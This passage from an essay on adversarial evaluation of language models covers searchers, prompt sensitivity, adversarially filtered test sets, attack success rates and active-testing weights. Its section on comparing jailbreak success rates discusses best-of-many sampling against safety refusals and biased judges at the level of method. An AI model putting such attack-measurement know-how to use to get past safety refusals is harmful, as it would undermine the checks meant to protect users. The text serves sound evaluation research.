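| Three abilities | 14,491 | 18,110 | 12,685 | 12,761 |

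The single scale won three of the four comparisons on hidden results. On the results used to fit the formulas, the versions with several abilities did best in every category, even after a penalty for their extra parameters. The version with three abilities has to estimate four numbers for each item from about eight pass rates, so it can easily fit a model's peculiarities on one item as if they were a general pattern. Its failure on hidden results shows that nine models are too few to measure several abilities, not that the models have only one.

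The Rasch formula predicted the hidden results for single items about as poorly as it had predicted the items from the searches, with a typical error between 0.22 and 0.26 in pass rate. In preliminary checks in two categories, Wang and colleagues found no dominant pattern in the formula's errors. They take this as consistent with a single ability, but several additional abilities of similar importance could produce the same result.

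A single ability score can predict a model's average pass rate correctly and still be wrong about every item. Suppose one model passes counting items 90% of the time and forbidden-letter items 10% of the time, and a second model does the reverse. On an even mix, both score 50%, so the formula gives them the same ability and predicts a 50% chance of passing each item, although neither model has any boundary items.

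The single scale can still be defended on the grounds that such errors mostly cancel over a long enough test. The typical error on hidden results corresponds to a misfit of about one logit per item near a pass rate of 0.5. If the misfits are independent, averaging over 50 items reduces that to 1/sqrt(50), or about 0.14 logits. This is close to the differences of 0.13 to 0.24 logits between the short test and the whole bank for models within the panel's range. That is precise enough to tell the strongest panel models from the weakest, since the panel's abilities span at least 1.8 logits in every category. However, averaging doesn't reduce the error on a single item, so a tester who wants to reuse a particular item on another model will have to run it again.

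The misfits may not be independent, though. In the counting and forbidden-letters case, a test with twice as many counting items would rank the first model well above the second, and adding more items in the same proportions would never correct this. Falcon's jump of 0.38 logits would make sense if the new items had a different mix of constraints from the anchor bank. Larger panels would make it possible to fit several abilities properly. An easier first step, using results Wang and colleagues already have, would be to remove all three Gemma models or all three Qwen models at once and check whether the removed models still get the same places when the scale is fitted to the rest of the panel.

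## Whether the results describe the model or the searcher

If a tester runs a search for 1,000 rounds and finds no item that the target model fails, the model may be very reliable, or the search may be bad at finding its failures. The result alone doesn't show which. A search can find only the items that its *searcher* can reach. The searcher is everything that determines which items get tried: the algorithm, the starting items, the operations that alter them, the rewriting model and the budget. Sceptics think most published results describe the searcher at least as much as the model.

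In HARDEN's baseline tests, Kumaran and colleagues made far fewer items harder with single rewrites than with the full search, even though both used the same rewriting model and checks. A tester who had tried only single rewrites would have concluded that realistic complications hardly affect these models. A larger budget or another rewriting model might make still more items harder than the full search did.

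A searcher may find a larger share of one model's failures than another's, which could change how the models rank. A weak searcher would preserve the ranking if it missed the same share of every model's failures. The table below uses invented numbers. Each searcher writes 100 items for each model, and the entries show how many the model fails.

| Invented numbers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
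| Searcher 1, which adds constraints | 42 | 20 |
| Searcher 2, which adds irrelevant text | 14 | 28 |

Searcher 1 finds twice as many failures in model A as in model B, while searcher 2 finds half as many. Both gaps are more than two standard errors, so a tester with only one searcher would report a clear winner and have no reason to doubt it. Averaging the two searchers gives 28 failures for A and 24 for B, but a third searcher could easily reverse that order.

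### Starting items and operations

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of requests and skills, and the fixed scripts for their longer conversations, limit what their search can find. They list 397 skills for the category of refusing harmful requests, but only 52 for answering harmless ones and 47 for keeping to a correct answer. Many of the skills come from earlier benchmarks or from published work on persuasion.

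The search can therefore find new combinations of known difficulties, but not new kinds of difficulty. If the last paragraph of a model's response often contradicts the first, and no skill on the list tests for that, more rounds won't reveal it. The anchor items won't either, because Wang and colleagues composed them from the same requests and skills.

### The rewriting model

A rewriting model that tends to add numbers to a question will produce few items that are hard because of an ambiguous pronoun. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) measured how much a search gains from using several different models. The search writes programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer memory. It sorts the programs into a grid by behavior, such as how much of the memory they touch, and keeps the best program in each cell.

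One experiment compared one model working alone, four copies of one model, and a team of four different models (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5). All three made about the same total number of calls. The single model filled 63.0% of the cells, the four copies 59.0% and the mixed team 80.6%. Splitting the work four ways therefore helped only when the models differed.

After each round, the members of a team sent one another their best programs. Between 42% and 48% of programs from a different model landed in a cell that the recipient had not yet filled, compared with 9% to 35% of programs from a copy of the same model. This fits the sceptics' claim that each model leaves its own gaps.

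The coverage comparison doesn't separate the models, so the mixed team may owe part of its lead to its strongest member. Donaghy and Rastogi also report a score that combines coverage with quality, but the mixed team ranks first in their table while the four copies rank first in a figure caption. They limit their conclusions to Core War, where a simulator measures each program's quality. The same experiment would be easy to run on prompts by giving HARDEN's task to four rewriting models and counting the kinds of hard variant that only one of them finds. Kumaran and colleagues used a single rewriting model and list this among their limitations.

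### Prompt wording and format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* how much a prompt's layout can affect a model's accuracy. They kept the content fixed and changed details such as the capitals in a label, the spacing after it, or whether the answer options had letters or Roman numerals. Their method, FormatSpread, is a bandit search over formats that uses Thompson sampling. It uses half its budget to look for the format with the highest accuracy and half to look for the one with the lowest. The spread is the difference between the two accuracies.

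On 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, ten random formats per task were enough to produce a median spread of 7.5 percentage points and a maximum of 76. GPT-3.5, which was available only through an API, had a median spread of 6.4 points across 320 formats, at a cost of less than $10 per task.

The spread also affected rankings. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other model led by at least 2 points in another format about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, as in the invented table above.

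Those models are now old, and more recent tests differ on how much of the problem remains. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes most of it to rigid marking. A program that expects the answer in one exact form will mark a correct reply wrong if the prompt's format leads the model to phrase it differently. For open-source models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the average rank correlation between prompts was 0.30 with rigid marking and 0.92 with a language model as the judge. Well-designed marking programs gave similarly stable results.

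*JudgeSense* (2026) points out that this leaves open how sensitive the judge is to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that it can be very sensitive, based on an experiment that ranked four models using five paraphrases of the judge's instructions. When the judge marked answers to reading questions, the models' positions changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between paraphrases. GPT-4o ranged from first to third place and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. However, the experiment used only 100 replies per task, so models of similar quality could easily swap places. The rate of reversals also depended strongly on the task.

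Changes to the items still matter for some models. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that a single surface change, such as a typo or extra spaces, altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure counts even one swap between neighbours, which would leave the rank correlation at 0.94, so the correlations are more informative. Without worked examples in the prompt, they were 0.87 to 0.91 after adding spaces around punctuation or splitting words, but only 0.63 to 0.67 after padding the prompt with quotation marks and line breaks.

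*MemToC* (2026) measures how often a model keeps its own answer when a tool returns a conflicting one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ranked first with one wording of the questions and last with another.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, provides the best evidence against the sceptics. The frontier models scored between 97% and 99% with no extra instructions, with an expert persona and with a restricted answer format, and the differences were small enough to pass a test of statistical equivalence. The small models showed no significant differences either, but their results varied too much to establish equivalence.

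However, a score of 98% is less sensitive to wording than a score near 50%. If a new wording makes every question half a logit harder, a pass rate of 98% falls to about 97%, but one of 50% falls to 38%. The LSAT result therefore doesn't show that rewording has little effect on boundary items. A tester can check by running each item in several wordings, and *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) cites earlier work that recommends this for evaluation in general.

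### Test sets built against one model

Before language models could write good test items, researchers built hard test sets by filtering existing questions or by paying people to write new ones that a particular model would get wrong. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when that model, called the adversary, changes.

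Phang and colleagues used a filter called AFLite. It trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of each question, removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats this until few questions drop out. A tester with only an API couldn't run the filter, because it needs the adversary's weights, but it selects for difficulty in much the same way as a search. They used 18 models as adversaries in turn and tested all 18 on every filtered set.

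Stronger adversaries produced sets that were harder for all models. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. When one of the strongest models was the adversary, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

The order of the models changed from one adversary to the next. Some of this was probably noise, because on the hardest sets all the scores were within about 10 points of each other. But noise doesn't explain why models fell in the ranking on sets filtered with their own underlying model. All except the weakest dropped, usually by several places, and none rose. The filter also favoured questions that human annotators had disagreed on, so the rankings depended heavily on the most doubtful answer keys.

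Adversarial NLI, a test set from 2020, shows the same penalty when people write the questions. The writers tried to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the next two. When Phang and colleagues tested a range of models on the RoBERTa rounds, most scored near chance, but the large version of RoBERTa scored well below it. Those questions had been chosen because RoBERTa got them wrong, which put it at a disadvantage the other models didn't have.

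In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly divided workers into three groups, which all wrote questions about the same passages. One group earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model BERT, another earned a bonus for each question that fooled a different model, ELECTRA, and the third had no model to fool.

The questions that fooled BERT did not just exploit its quirks, since most of the difficulty carried over to RoBERTa, which none of the workers had tried to fool. RoBERTa's answers exactly matched the reference for 7.3% of these questions, compared with 28.6% of a random selection of questions from the same group of workers and 32.7% of questions from the group with no model. (The published scores for ELECTRA are similar, but most of them repeat BERT's to the decimal, which looks like a copying error.)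 Some of the questions that fooled BERT may have been faulty, since a wrong reference answer would lower every model's score, although other workers checked about a fifth of the questions.

The training results offer more support to the sceptics. Models trained on questions written to fool a model usually did better on other adversarial sets but worse on 12 other question sets. For example, RoBERTa trained on the questions that fooled BERT beat RoBERTa trained on ordinary questions by 6 to 9 points on three adversarial sets from an earlier project, whose writers had worked against three different models. Questions written to fool a model therefore seem to share features that ordinary questions lack, apparently because people use similar tricks whichever model they face. Kaushik and colleagues noticed, for instance, that more of the adversarial questions require reasoning with numbers.

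### Comparing attack success rates

Safety testers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an attack gets the model to comply with. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons between these rates are meaningless because the rates measure different things.

The number of attempts alone can explain a large gap in success rates. In one published comparison, a new method succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. The new method used the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the older method used a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two figures don't show which method is better.

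The judge can create a gap between models that are equally safe. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which α is 0.5 for both models and the judge labels 80% of each model's replies correctly, but the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. It follows that t and f are 0.76 and 0.16 for the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. A tester who checks only the judge's overall accuracy would miss this difference in its errors.

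The starting requests can also make the results misleading. One study reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's usage policy restricts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests and judged that answering would clearly break the policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such a set may only mean that the model answers reasonable questions.

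### What one find proves

Defenders of search can accept nearly all of this criticism and still value the results. If a model keeps failing a valid item on retest, the weakness is real, however the searcher found it. A poor searcher may miss weaknesses, but it can't produce a false one unless the item or the judge is faulty. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of attacks from their criticism because an "existence proof" doesn't depend on comparing rates.

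The defence also applies to the invented table. Model A may really be worse with constraints and model B with irrelevant text, in which case both searchers measured something true. It would still be a mistake to present either result as a general ranking. But searcher 1 may habitually phrase constraints in a way that confuses only model A. A tester could check by having searcher 2 write some items with constraints. If model A still does worse on them, the difficulty comes from the constraints themselves rather than searcher 1's phrasing.

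A search that finds no failures is harder to defend as evidence about the model. The evidence is stronger if the same searcher, with the same budget, has found many failures in similar models, but the searcher may still be unable to find the target's weaknesses.

### From a search to a failure rate

A meeting assistant that answers 10% of the questions in a failure search incorrectly may get far fewer of its users' questions wrong, because the search looks for questions it will get wrong. Random sampling avoids this problem, and it can also support an upper limit on the failure rate, which passes in a search cannot. If a model fails 1% of ordinary requests, 300 random requests will all pass only about 5% of the time, so 300 passes are good evidence that the rate is below 1%.

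Random sampling is wasteful when failures are rare, however. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, describe a compromise. The tester draws more often from the prompts that seem likely to fail, but records the probability of each choice and uses it to correct the result. In the simplest version, with a pool of N prompts, each result gets a weight of

1/(Nq),

where q is the probability of drawing that prompt. A prompt that the tester was twice as likely to draw as under uniform sampling counts half as much.

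Suppose a company has a pool of 10,000 real user requests, and 1,000 of them look risky. The tester makes 200 draws, each with an even chance of coming from the risky requests or from the other 9,000. A risky request then has a probability of 0.5/1,000 per draw and a weight of 0.2, while any other request has a weight of 1.8. If 20 of 100 risky requests fail and 1 of 100 others fails, the raw failure rate is 10.5%. The weighted rate is

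(20 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8)/200 = 2.9%.

This matches the direct calculation, which adds 20% of the risky tenth of the pool to 1% of the rest. At these rates, the standard error is about 1.0 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for 200 uniform draws. The gain is small because the few failures among the other requests have large weights.

Kossen and colleagues use a more elaborate weight, because their method never draws the same prompt twice. For draw number m out of M, it is

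1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is now the probability of choosing that prompt from those still left. In the example, the first draw would have a weight of about 0.22 or 1.78, close to the simple values. If the tester ends up trying the whole pool, M equals N and every weight is 1, as it should be.

The estimate is unbiased even if the tester misjudges which prompts are risky, as long as every remaining prompt has some chance of selection at each draw. Misjudging the risk does make the estimate noisier, because a failure on a prompt with a very small q gets a very large weight. Noise is lowest when the selection probabilities are proportional to each prompt's expected loss, which for pass-or-fail results is its chance of failing. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) adds easily obtained predictions of the results for the whole pool and uses the sampled trials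 mainly to correct the predictions' errors. It also provides confidence intervals that are valid for large samples.

Most searches can't be corrected in this way. Bisection and staircases give one item a probability of 1 and all the others 0, and evolutionary search writes items that were never in any pool. Skill-Guided Boundary Search chooses its requests and skills partly at random, so a tester could in principle calculate the probabilities. But the corrected figure would describe all possible combinations of requests and skills, which are very different from what users ask. A tester who wants a failure rate as well as a list of weaknesses needs a sample of real requests in addition to the search.

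### Crossing searchers with models

A tester can measure how far the results depend on the searcher by running several searchers on several models:

1. Choose at least three searchers that share as little as possible, with different starting items, operations and rewriting models, and give them equal budgets.
2. Run every searcher on every model at least twice, with different random choices.
3. Pool the finds, remove faulty items and have a judge that took no part in the searches mark all later replies.
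4. Retest every find on every model with new trials.
5. Calculate how much of the variation in failure rates comes from the searcher, from the model and from the interaction between them.

Interaction is what remains after accounting for the average effect of each searcher and each model. In the invented table, the overall average is 26 failures. Searcher 1 averages 5 above that and searcher 2 averages 5 below, while model A averages 2 above and model B 2 below. These effects alone would give model A 26 + 5 + 2 = 33 failures under searcher 1. The table shows 42, so the interaction is 9, and its size is the same in the other three cells. Squaring 5, 2 and 9 gives 25, 4 and 81, so about 23% of the variation comes from the searcher, 4% from the model and 74% from the interaction.

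A large searcher effect does little harm by itself, since it makes every model look better or worse together. Only an interaction between searcher and model can reverse the models' ranking. It is best to do the calculation in logits, so that ceiling and floor effects aren't mistaken for interaction.

The second run of each search in step 2 shows how much of the apparent interaction is chance. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) uses this kind of baseline for judges. It measures how often a judge with its default setup picks a different winner when rerun, which was 2.0% of the time, before attributing changed verdicts to new instructions.

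In the step 4 retest, each model is at a disadvantage on the items found against it. To compare models A and B fairly, the tester should use items found against neither, which requires at least one more model. Phang and colleagues similarly advise against measuring a set's difficulty with the model that helped to build it. Closely related models may share the disadvantage, so any extra model should come from a different family than A and B.

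If three searchers each ran twice on each of five models, with 20 finds per run, the pool would contain 600 items. Testing every item ten times on all five models would take 30,000 calls, fewer than one boundary search can use at its limit. The 30 searches would need additional calls. Ten trials give little information about a single item, but the comparison uses averages over hundreds of items.

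Parts of this design already exist. Phang and colleagues paired each of 18 adversaries with each of 18 models, but used the same filter throughout. Wang and colleagues ran one searcher on nine models and tested every item it found on all nine. Their results can show how the models differ on that searcher's items, but not whether another searcher would rank the models in the same order. Running a second searcher, with its own requests, skills and rewriting model, on the same nine models could test this.
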